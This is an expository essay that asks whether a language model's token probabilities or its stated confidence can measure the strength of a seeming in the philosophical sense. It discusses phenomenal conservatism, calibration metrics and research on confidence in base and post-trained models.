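# Token probabilities and stated confidence as measures of how strongly something seems true

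## Seemings, their strength, and two ways to read confidence from a language model

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, a seeming is the state a person is in when something strikes them as true. Philosophers also call it an appearance or, when it comes from thinking a claim over, an intuition. Seemings vary in strength. Someone can have a faint seeming that they locked the door this morning and an overwhelming one that two and two make four. Many philosophers hold that a seeming gives a person some justification for believing what seems true, and that a stronger seeming gives more.

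Language models, the programs behind chatbots, yield two numbers that look a little like felt strength: the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, and the confidence it states when a user asks how sure it is. Researchers read both as measures of confidence. Could either number, or some state inside the model behind both, play the role that felt strength plays in a person? The answer depends on what that role is, which takes some philosophy to spell out.

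### Seemings and the justification they give

Someone looks out of the window at a squirrel, and it seems to them that there is a squirrel outside. That is a perceptual seeming. For a memory, Tucker, in *Seemings and Justification*, offers his breakfast: he believes he ate cereal because he seems to remember eating it. For an intellectual case, consider the claim that nothing completely blue is at the same time red. It just seems true, and no looking or remembering comes into it. (The squirrel and the colours are examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*.)

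A seeming need not be a mental image. Tucker imagines looking at his wife alongside a stranger who has never met her. Their visual images might match in every detail, but it is utterly obvious to Tucker that this is his wife, while that does not seem true to the stranger at all. Other philosophers think perceptual seemings are sensory experiences, but on either view a seeming has a claim as its content.

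Phenomenal conservatism is the view that seemings justify beliefs. Michael Huemer's *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) holds that if it seems to a person that p, then, "in the absence of defeaters," that person "thereby has at least some degree of justification for believing that p." "Thereby" means that the seeming supplies the justification by itself, so the person does not also need to believe that their eyes or memory are reliable. Huemer later added "at least some degree" so that a "weak and wavering" appearance would not give anyone full justification for a belief.

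Justification of this sort is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something defeats it. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens justification one would otherwise have. Some defeaters, called rebutting defeaters, are evidence that the claim is false. For example, a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Others, called undercutting defeaters, are evidence that the appearance is a poor guide, whether or not the claim is true. If an object looks red and the viewer then learns that red lamps are shining on it, the object may still be red, but the viewer can no longer judge its color well by looking. Neither sort has to change how things look. The stick, for instance, still looks bent to someone who can feel that it is straight.

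Huemer grants some justification even to a claim that strikes someone as true at a glance. He can do so because defeaters can remove that justification, and they usually do, since most people have good reason to think that haste leads to mistakes. A careless belief can therefore be badly justified however strongly it seems true.

Huemer's boldest argument for phenomenal conservatism is that anyone who rejects it does so because of how things seem to them, and so relies on the source they reject. Many critics have attacked this argument, and Tucker does not endorse it, though he accepts phenomenal conservatism. The principle also has a more modest appeal as a description of what people already do when they have no reason for doubt.

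### What strength has to do

Writers on seemings do not agree on an account of strength, but their work yields six conditions. A number read from a language model would have to meet them to play the role that strength plays in a person.

1. Strength comes in degrees, from faint to overwhelming.
2. It attaches to a proposition, meaning the claim itself, whatever sentence expresses it.
3. The person feels it.
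4. It can exist, and be high, when the person does not believe the claim.
5. It inclines the person to assent to the claim.
6. It sets how much initial justification the person has, so that a stronger seeming gives more.

Philosophers agree that seemings come in degrees, but there is some disagreement over what varies. Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, describes the variation as one of clarity or vividness. A claim may be hazy to someone rushed or distracted and clear to someone with time to think. (He calls these states "presentations" and uses "seeming" for something else, but they are closely related to seemings in the sense used here.) Koksvik (2017), in *The phenomenology of intuition*, replies that clarity and strength can vary separately. It might seem to someone, clearly but only weakly, that torturing one innocent person to save twenty is permissible, and seem both clearly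 and strongly that it is permissible to save a thousand. The example looks right, since the weaker intuition isn't blurry. Koksvik takes strength to consist in what he calls pushiness, the felt push towards believing the claim.

The condition about propositions rests on the fact that seemings can be wrong. In *Phenomenal Conservatism*, Moretti gives the example of an apparent cat on a mat that turns out to be a hologram. The appearance was inaccurate, which would hardly be possible unless it had content that can be true or false. Rewording a claim may well change how strongly it seems true to someone, but the claim is still what seems true, and the strength of that seeming isn't divided between two sentences that say the same thing.

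Smithies's *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* takes from Huemer three features that all seemings share: there is something it is like to have one, it represents the world as being some way, and it does so with a special forcefulness. Seeing a tree has this forcefulness, unlike picturing one. Nobody has defined the forcefulness in simpler terms, so its defenders rely on examples and metaphors, such as Tucker's that a seeming "recommends" its content as true. Philosophers disagree about whether a state without any feeling could play the same role.

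Illusions are evidence that seemings are distinct from beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Similarly, in mathematics, it seems true that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, though logicians know that this leads to contradiction. Bengson concludes that how clearly something presents itself is not a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, since a person can have almost no credence in a claim that still presents itself vividly. McAllister's *Seemings as Sui Generis* gives a case in which the strength of a seeming also differs from the strength of the evidence. Someone walks past a roulette table and it seems to them, for no reason they can name, that the ball will land on red. Their evidence makes red no better than an even bet. They would be foolish to bet on the seeming,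 but having it breaks no rule of reasoning.

The inclination to assent is a looser condition than the others. Koksvik says that it takes felt effort to withhold belief from an intuition, but not from a claim one merely entertains. But inclination and seeming can each occur without the other, and Bengson gives an example of each. A scientist reads decisive evidence against his pet theory and still feels drawn to it, only because he wants it to be true, although it no longer seems true to him. A philosopher is so sure of her arguments against a certain possibility that she feels no temptation to believe it, even though it still strikes her as real. So a strong seeming should tend to move a person towards assent, but a single case where it doesn't proves little.

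Strength matters to epistemology because of the last condition. As Smithies reads Huemer, a seeming gives justification in proportion to its strength, and when two seemings conflict, their relative strengths determine how much justification each claim ends up with. Koksvik also holds that justification rises and falls with the strength of an intuition. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object in *Not So Phenomenal!* that, among other problems, such a rule neglects base rates, meaning how common the thing in question was to begin with.

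### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Researchers call these scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and one alone means little. A function called softmax turns the whole set into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

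$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and $p_i$ its probability. If there are three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers of *e* are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities sum to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if the total for the others falls.

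An answer's token probability depends on which tokens we choose to count as alternatives. To compare token probabilities with stated confidence, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only the tokens that are viable answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the letters A to D of a multiple-choice question get 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other 0.50 goes to tokens that aren't answers. Rescaling raises A's probability from 0.30 to 0.60.

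The program writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.65. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often correct for length by taking the *T*-th root for an answer of *T* tokens, which gives about 0.87 here. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model has by construction. The model produces stated confidence when someone asks for it.

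What a token probability means depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then train it further to follow instructions or earn rewards, and the result is called a post-trained model. The familiar chatbots are all post-trained. In a base model, a probability of 0.50 on a word is roughly a forecast that half of the passages that begin this way continue with that word. Post-training adjusts these probabilities to serve other goals, so they may no longer work as forecasts.

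### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, then among the answers that get 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

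$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b* and $N$ the number overall. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

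A confidence score can have an ECE of 0 and still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is 0. But right and wrong answers have the same score, so AUROC is 0.5, and using the score to choose which answers to double-check would work no better than choosing at random. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has zero ECE.

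If the same 70 right answers instead have a confidence of 0.45 and the 30 wrong ones 0.35, AUROC is 1, because every right answer outranks every wrong one, but ECE is very poor, at 0.49. A user who took the numbers literally would distrust every answer, even though someone who knew about the offset could separate the right answers from the wrong ones without error. *CALIBER* (2026) reports both measures for this reason.

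Whether ECE or AUROC is the fairer measure depends on what the score is meant to represent. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, which a token score need not be. AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Order is also what applies most easily to seemings, which Koksvik and Bengson describe as stronger or weaker, clearer or hazier, without putting them on a scale from 0 to 1.

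The six conditions on strength do not include calibration or ranking. Huemer imagines a brain in a vat, to which everything appears just as it does to an ordinary person. Its beliefs about its surroundings are unreliable, but he thinks its appearances still justify them. For someone who agrees with him, a number could measure the strength of a seeming despite being badly calibrated, and good calibration would not guarantee that it does.

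### One answer, four numbers

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. In this invented example, the model gives the complete answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.50, "It's Canberra" 0.20, "Sydney" 0.25, and all other answers a combined 0.05. How confident is the model that the capital is Canberra?

| Measure | How one gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | Read off the probability of the exact answer "Canberra" | 0.50 |
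| Semantic confidence | Add up all the answers that mean Canberra | 0.70 |
| P(True) | Show the model the answer and read the probability of "True" | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 95% |

String probability is the token probability of one particular wording. Semantic confidence adds the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning, here 0.50 plus 0.20, assuming that no answer in the last 0.05 also means Canberra. In practice nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers sample answers, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share of the sample as the estimate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies calibration using sampled answers grouped by meaning.

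The gap between 0.50 and 0.70 comes only from how the answer is worded. If the user had added "reply with the name of the city only", the 0.20 on "It's Canberra" might have moved to plain "Canberra". String probability would then have risen to 0.70 without changing semantic confidence.

For P(True), the researcher starts a fresh prompt that contains the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the next token before the model writes anything. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds together the probabilities of variants such as "True" with a leading space or in capitals, so that probability spread across different spellings still counts toward the score. The alternatives are now "True" and "False", and no longer include Sydney. A second prompt could propose Sydney and produce a score of, say, 0.30. The two scores would then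 add up to 1.20, which would be incoherent for credences in rival answers, but the procedure doesn't rule it out. Seemings can behave like this too, since two claims that cannot both be true may each seem true when considered alone.

The stated 95% is text, and it has a token probability of its own. The model might have put 0.60 on "95%" and 0.30 on "90%", and a second run could then give a different figure with nothing else changed. Stated figures also look different from the rest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models often round them to multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities fall on such a value. (In the models compared there, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, so the direction of the gap in the Canberra example is no guide to real models.)

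The four figures are consistent with one another because they measure different things: how likely this wording is, how often the answers have this meaning, how likely "True" is after a proposed answer, and what number the model writes when asked for one. A person's credence that Canberra is the capital would be a single figure. Canberra is the capital, so the stated 95% is the closest of the four to the truth on this question, but that isn't evidence of good calibration, because a model that wrote 95% after every answer, including "Sydney", would have done just as well here.

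## The case for token probability

A strong seeming inclines a person to say yes. When someone asks a language model a yes-or-no question, the model computes a probability for "yes" before it writes a word, and that probability reflects how inclined it is to agree. The case for token probability is that this number, or one close to it, is the strength of a seeming in a model. The number is attractive because it exists for any claim that fits into a question, comes in fine degrees, and is part of how the model produces its answer, whereas a stated confidence is another answer.

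### The Minimal Assent Connection

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition called the Minimal Assent Connection. The definition is meant as an account of credence, or strength of belief, so applying it to seemings extends the paper's proposal.

They begin with the probability of "yes" after a question about the claim *p*:

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{Is it the case that } p?)$$

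This comes out too low, for two reasons. A model can agree in other words, such as "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and call the total *as(p)*. Some probability also goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree, like a chatbot's stock refusal to discuss a topic. To set those aside, they add up the ways of dissenting as well, *ds(p)*, and take assent as a share of the two:

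$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose someone asks a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45, other ways of agreeing 0.15, "no" 0.04, other ways of disagreeing 0.01, and everything else 0.35. The simple version gives a credence of 0.45. The corrected version divides the 0.60 for agreeing by the 0.65 for agreeing or disagreeing, which gives about 0.92. Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so in practice Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.45 out of 0.49, also about 0.92.

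They leave replies like "I am quite sure that *p*" off the list of assents. Such a reply assents to *p*, but it also reports how confident the model is, and they want to check whether that report matches the credence. The comparison would be partly circular if the report helped determine the credence. They also don't require a model's credences in *p* and in not-*p* to add up to 1. If they don't add up to 1, the model still has credences on their account, but those credences aren't fully rational. They restrict the account to revealed belief, the kind that shows in answers, so it doesn't apply to a model that has learned to lie.

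Token probability does well on several of the six conditions for a measure of strength. It comes in degrees. It reflects the proposition more closely than string probability does because it doesn't depend on the wording of the answer, though the wording of the question still matters, sometimes a lot. It also directly measures the lean toward assent.

The Minimal Assent Connection is hard to reconcile with the condition that a seeming can be strong when the person doesn't believe it. Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion will say "no" when asked if they differ in length, although they still look different. The Minimal Assent Connection would give that person a low number, which matches their belief but not how strongly the lines seem to differ. Hofweber and colleagues also expect a claim with a high credence to be harder to give up when new evidence comes in. That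 too is a feature of belief, since the lines still look different after they have been measured.

A defender could also use another token probability, that of the text of the claim itself, which does not depend on what the model would say if asked. Psychologists have found that something a bit like this probability affects how true a claim feels to people.

### Ease of processing in people

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) define processing fluency as how easy a stimulus feels to process. They review evidence that people treat this ease as a sign of truth. In a 1977 experiment, participants heard forty statements, some true and some false, and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a second session they rated forty statements, twenty of them repeated from the first, and judged the repeats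 more likely to be true than the new ones.

Repetition isn't the only thing that produces the effect. People are more likely to judge "Osorno is in Chile" true if the words contrast sharply with the background. They find "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Researchers have also varied how predictable the last word of a sentence is. For example, "trail" is easier to process at the end of a sentence about lost hikers than at the end of one about a company building something new.

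That last manipulation is close to what a language model computes. The model gives predictable words a high probability, and it tends to do the same for text that recurs in its training data. So if ease of processing is part of what makes claims feel true to people, token probability might play the same role in a model. There are two problems with this suggestion.

The first is that fluency looks more like a cause of strength than like strength itself. In a 2007 study by Unkelbach, some participants were trained on statements where all the easy-to-read ones were false and all the hard-to-read ones true. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often. The reversal also carried over from text contrast to repetition, so that they judged new statements true more often than repeated ones. The favoured cues presumably still made statements easier to process, but that ease now counted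 against them. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that hearing something again can make it seem more fake as well as more true, which is hard to explain if fluency simply is a feeling of truth. By analogy, a claim's token probability would affect its strength, and the model could in principle learn to treat high probability as a sign of either truth or falsehood.

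The other problem concerns how much fluency has to do with truth. Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in relying on it as long as most of the statements they meet are true. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

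They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true). If 90% of the statements someone has encountered are true, a fluent one has a 90% chance of being true. In experiments, people judge roughly 60% of repeated statements true. Someone who did that in this example would be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

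This is better than chance, which is all Reber and Unkelbach require. But on their assumption, fluency doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones among those the person has met, so its AUROC for those statements would be 0.5. They do give a reason to expect better in practice. The Great Pyramid has one true height, but people can give any number of false figures for it, so the true figure should appear more often than any particular false one. A system that tracked how often each answer appeared would have a graded signal of truth, and training a language model to predict text produces roughly such a system.

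### Why training on prediction favors calibration

Suppose that after passages of a certain kind, token *i* comes next in a share $q_i$ of cases, and that a model gives it probability $p_i$. Training penalizes the model by $-\ln p$ for the token that actually came next, so a token that the model considered unlikely costs a lot. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(p) = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

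To find where this is lowest, compare it with the loss of a model whose probabilities equal the shares:

$$L(p) - L(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For any positive number *x*, $\ln x$ is at most $x - 1$, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. Putting $p_i/q_i$ in place of *x* gives

$$L(p) - L(q) \;\ge\; -\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i = 0$$

So training penalizes any set of probabilities that differs from the true shares. If "Canberra" comes next in 70% of cases and something else in 30%, a model that gives it 0.70 has an average loss of 0.611. Overconfidence, such as giving it 0.90, raises the loss to 0.765, and underconfidence, such as giving it 0.50, raises it to 0.693.

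The shares in this derivation are shares of text. If 70% of the passages that begin a certain way go on to repeat a common mistake, the loss is lowest when the model gives the mistake a probability of 0.70. Defenders of stated confidence object more generally that the probability of a word isn't the probability of an event. The result also describes a model that has reached the lowest possible loss. Real models haven't, so we need experiments to find out how close they come.

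### Kadavath and colleagues' experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran many of the early experiments, which they report in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the lettered options were close to how often those options were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. It held up even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

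Multiple-choice questions are an easy case, though, because each answer is a single token, so paraphrases don't divide the probability, and the model only has to compare the options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability. Twenty worked examples didn't fix this. The result is a problem for using these probabilities to measure how strongly something seems true, because a claim can seem true or false to a person who isn't comparing it with alternatives.

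P(True) addresses this by having the model judge one answer at a time, and here the researchers used the model's own answers to open questions. Without worked examples, the results were poorly calibrated, with typical answers given a probability near 50%, but P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved this separation, perhaps because the examples came from the same test and gave the model some idea of how often answers there are right. On short answers, the model did better still when it could see five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

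Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would get it right. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". A model trained on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia, but only 0.624 on school math problems. P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

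P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests this by comparing two models of the same size, trained on different data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions it got right and 0.408 on those it got wrong. The second model's averaged 0.477 and 0.409. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the gap of about six points is small, and P(IK) may well mostly reflect general difficulty.

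### From tokens to meanings

Open-ended questions require semantic confidence, which adds up the probabilities of the different wordings of an answer. This would also be calibrated if a model matched its training text perfectly. No model does, and the derivation above doesn't rule out small errors on individual tokens adding up to a large error in semantic confidence, for example about what the capital of Australia is.

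Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why this mostly doesn't happen. They start with a function *B*, which takes a question and an answer and returns the class that the answer belongs to. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one class and "Rome" into another. For a question *x*, the model's probability for class *k* is then the total for all the answers *z* in it:

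$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The largest of these is the model's semantic confidence. The theory allows any grouping at all. Grouping by meaning is the case of interest.

They then relate calibration over the classes to the model's loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it has 70% semantic confidence. We can improve it by multiplying the probability of every answer in the top class by about 0.64 whenever its confidence is 70%, then rescaling, which brings the confidence down to 60%. The relative probabilities of the wordings within each class stay the same, so only the part of the loss that depends on the class changes. On these questions, that part falls from about 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, would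 lower its loss. They also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.

The theorem doesn't show that any actual model is in this condition. For that, they assume that training a base model removes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This conjecture has some support from an earlier theorem, which shows roughly that if small networks can represent an adjustment, then that adjustment can't improve the best network in a family of slightly larger ones. The assumption is fairly weak, since it requires only that no easily learned improvements remain, not that the model be the best possible.

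A model produces one token at a time, so it can't lower the probability of all the Paris-type answers at once. It has to start by adjusting the probability of each possible first token by the right amount. Suppose the model needs to multiply the probability of the top class by 0.64. If 90% of the answers that begin with a certain token end up in that class, the token's probability should be multiplied by about 0.68 (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.1) before rescaling. If only 10% do, the factor is about 0.96. To apply the right factor, the model needs an estimate of where each opening is likely to lead, and the adjustment is easier to learn if it already has one.

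Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities given these forecasts. The adjustment is therefore simple to represent, and they conjecture that this makes it easy to learn. In practice they test a simplified condition, which is whether the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, before writing anything. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right to do this. If it will say "Sydney" 60% of the time, it only has to predict the 60%.

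This is probably the best argument for taking token probability seriously as a measure of strength. If the account is right, a calibrated base model's probabilities reflect something about the answer's meaning that is settled before the wording is. That is much closer to a claim's seeming true than the mere fact that one string is more likely than another.

### What the tests found

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because the equivalence depends on the cross-entropy loss. It also gives no reason to expect it when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before doing the reasoning.

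Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions: school math, harder competition-style math, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier models. The six configurations combined a base or instruction-tuned model with one of three answer styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (on the math only) step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and ran more than 650 evaluations in all.

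Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as one would expect if calibration depends on the meaning of the answer. Model size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, but the two findings may concern different abilities.

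Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To isolate the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version was well calibrated. A version trained further on example answers, with the same cross-entropy loss, was more or less well calibrated too. A third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimization, was much worse calibrated. This is good evidence that the training objective matters, but it comes from a single family of models, and direct preference optimization is a substitute for reinforcement learning rather than an example of it.

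Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration on math even in base models, making them underconfident. When a model was sampled many times on a school math problem, its most common final answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and give various wrong answers in the other 20. Semantic confidence is then 0.60, although answers like this are right nearly every time. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer the same kind of problem without reasoning first, though they got fewer right.

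To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers gave each of five base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a small add-on trained to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to school math problems. The original model tended to be well calibrated when the add-on succeeded. Calibration was poor when the add-on failed, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results fit the theory, but they are only 15 data points from one model family on one set of questions.

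The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect trouble with TruthfulQA, because the usual answers to its questions are misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues got good results on it, but they used a format in which the model could see the options. Similarly, a popular myth may seem true to people mainly because they have heard it so often.

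### What post-training does to the case

Post-training and step-by-step reasoning both break calibration. The chatbots people use are post-trained, and many of them also reason step by step before they answer. OpenAI had already reported the effect of post-training in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074.

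To see why rewards would do this, suppose again that "Canberra" is right 70% of the time and something else 30%, and that a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it says "Canberra" with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. The cross-entropy loss would have held the probability at 0.70, but this reward pushes it to 1, and would do so even if "Canberra" were right only 51% of the time. The probability then reflects which answer to give rather than how strongly the evidence favors it. Similarly, a person who thinks Canberra slightly more likely than Sydney will say "Canberra" every time, even though it doesn't seem overwhelmingly true to them.

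A defender can reply that token probabilities may be distorted but still in the right order. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this. One of their models, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, looked very poorly calibrated. They largely fixed this on three different tests by dividing all the logits by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities, which is called raising the temperature. If two options have logits 4 apart, this lowers the favorite's probability from 0.98 to 0.83. When each question has two options, applying the same temperature to all of them never changes which of two questions gets the more confident answer, so the fix changes only the scale. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a comparison in which a temperature fitted to questions with known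 answers cut ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%.

This reply is somewhat persuasive for seemings, since calibration isn't one of the six conditions and a measure that correctly ranked seemings by strength would be useful. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix, and developers have used it much more heavily since 2022.

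There are also signs that the order is partly lost, at least to an outside observer. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Softmax can't produce a true 1, so the reported 1.0s must come from rounding. The logits may preserve finer differences, but someone who has only the reported probabilities can't recover them. Those probabilities therefore can't rank nearly half of GPT-4o mini's answers against each other, and these are the answers at the top of the scale, where degrees of strength matter most.

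Another option is to use the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, as *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) both do. This makes sense as engineering, but it is an odd way to measure how strongly something seems true to a model. The number would come from one model and the answer from another, and post-training may have changed how strongly things seem true to the model that answers, if anything seems true to it at all.

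Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs have truth as their standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. A base model's internal states have the function of predicting text, and they can do that well even when they represent the world falsely. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, while models whose later training rewards truthfulness might. The argument appears to apply to seemings too, since a seeming is also inaccurate when its content is false. If they are right and the argument does extend this far, the models with the best-calibrated token probabilities generally have no seemings for those probabilities to measure.

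One can reject that argument and hold that predicting mostly true text is enough of a connection to the truth. The calibration results would then support token probability as a measure of strength in base models that answer directly. For the post-trained models that people use, one can defend only the weaker claim that the more probable of two answers is usually the one that seems more strongly true. A probability of 0.98 would not by itself show how strongly an answer seems true.

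## The case for stated confidence

People usually find out how strongly something seems true to someone by asking them. The case for stated confidence is that this also works for a language model, so the model's own report is the best measure of how strongly something seems true to it.

One advantage of asking for a report, rather than measuring the probability of an answer, is that the question can be about the seeming itself. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can report that the lines look very unequal and also that they are sure the lines are equal. The probability that they answer "yes" when asked whether the lines are equal reflects only the belief. A model could in principle give both reports, but researchers nearly always ask it how likely its answer is to be right, which is a question about credence. Most of the evidence on stated confidence is therefore evidence about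 the strength of a seeming only to the extent that strength and credence are correlated.

### Guessing a toss and reporting the odds

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that people use language models for several tasks that call for different probabilities, but interpret the probabilities as if there were only one task. Their example is a biased coin, say one that lands heads 60% of the time.

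Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the model's task is to continue a text as a human writer would, it should give "heads" a probability equal to how often writers put that word there. This could be well above 60%, say 80%, because models tend to favor heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. If the task is to guess the next toss, it should give "heads" a probability of 1. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the task is to give the chance of heads, it should write "60%".

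So a model can assign the word "heads" a probability of 0.80 or 1 without error, even though neither figure is the coin's chance of landing heads. Only the model's stated confidence is an estimate of that chance.

The gap between text and world extends beyond coins. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The gap between guessing and reporting is also general. Two models might give the same date of birth for someone, with only one adding that it isn't sure. If both are trying to be right, both should give that date every time, so the date would have the same probability for both even though one is less confident.

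Wagner and Abend imagine a writer who estimates the chance of an event and has a rule for turning that estimate into words. The probability of an answer matches the chance of the event if the estimate is correct and the writer picks answers at random in proportion to it. A writer who wants to be right has no reason to pick answers that way. If the question asks for the chance itself, this conflict disappears because the accurate answer is the estimate, though the estimate still has to be correct.

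On this view, we should expect post-trained models to have overconfident token probabilities, and calling those probabilities badly calibrated is a mistake. The argument also applies to the Minimal Assent Connection, Hofweber and colleagues' proposal to read credence from the probability of "yes". A model that answers as well as it can should say "yes" whenever someone asks if this coin will land heads. The formula would then give the model a credence of 1 in heads, even though the chance of heads is 60%.

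The abstract of *Position* on the conference website calls explicit reports the only theoretically sound method, but the paper itself leaves room for a separate, specially trained probability estimator. Wagner and Abend don't claim that current models report probabilities well. They think that better training could fix bad reports, whereas fixing token probabilities would mean changing the training text or the loss.

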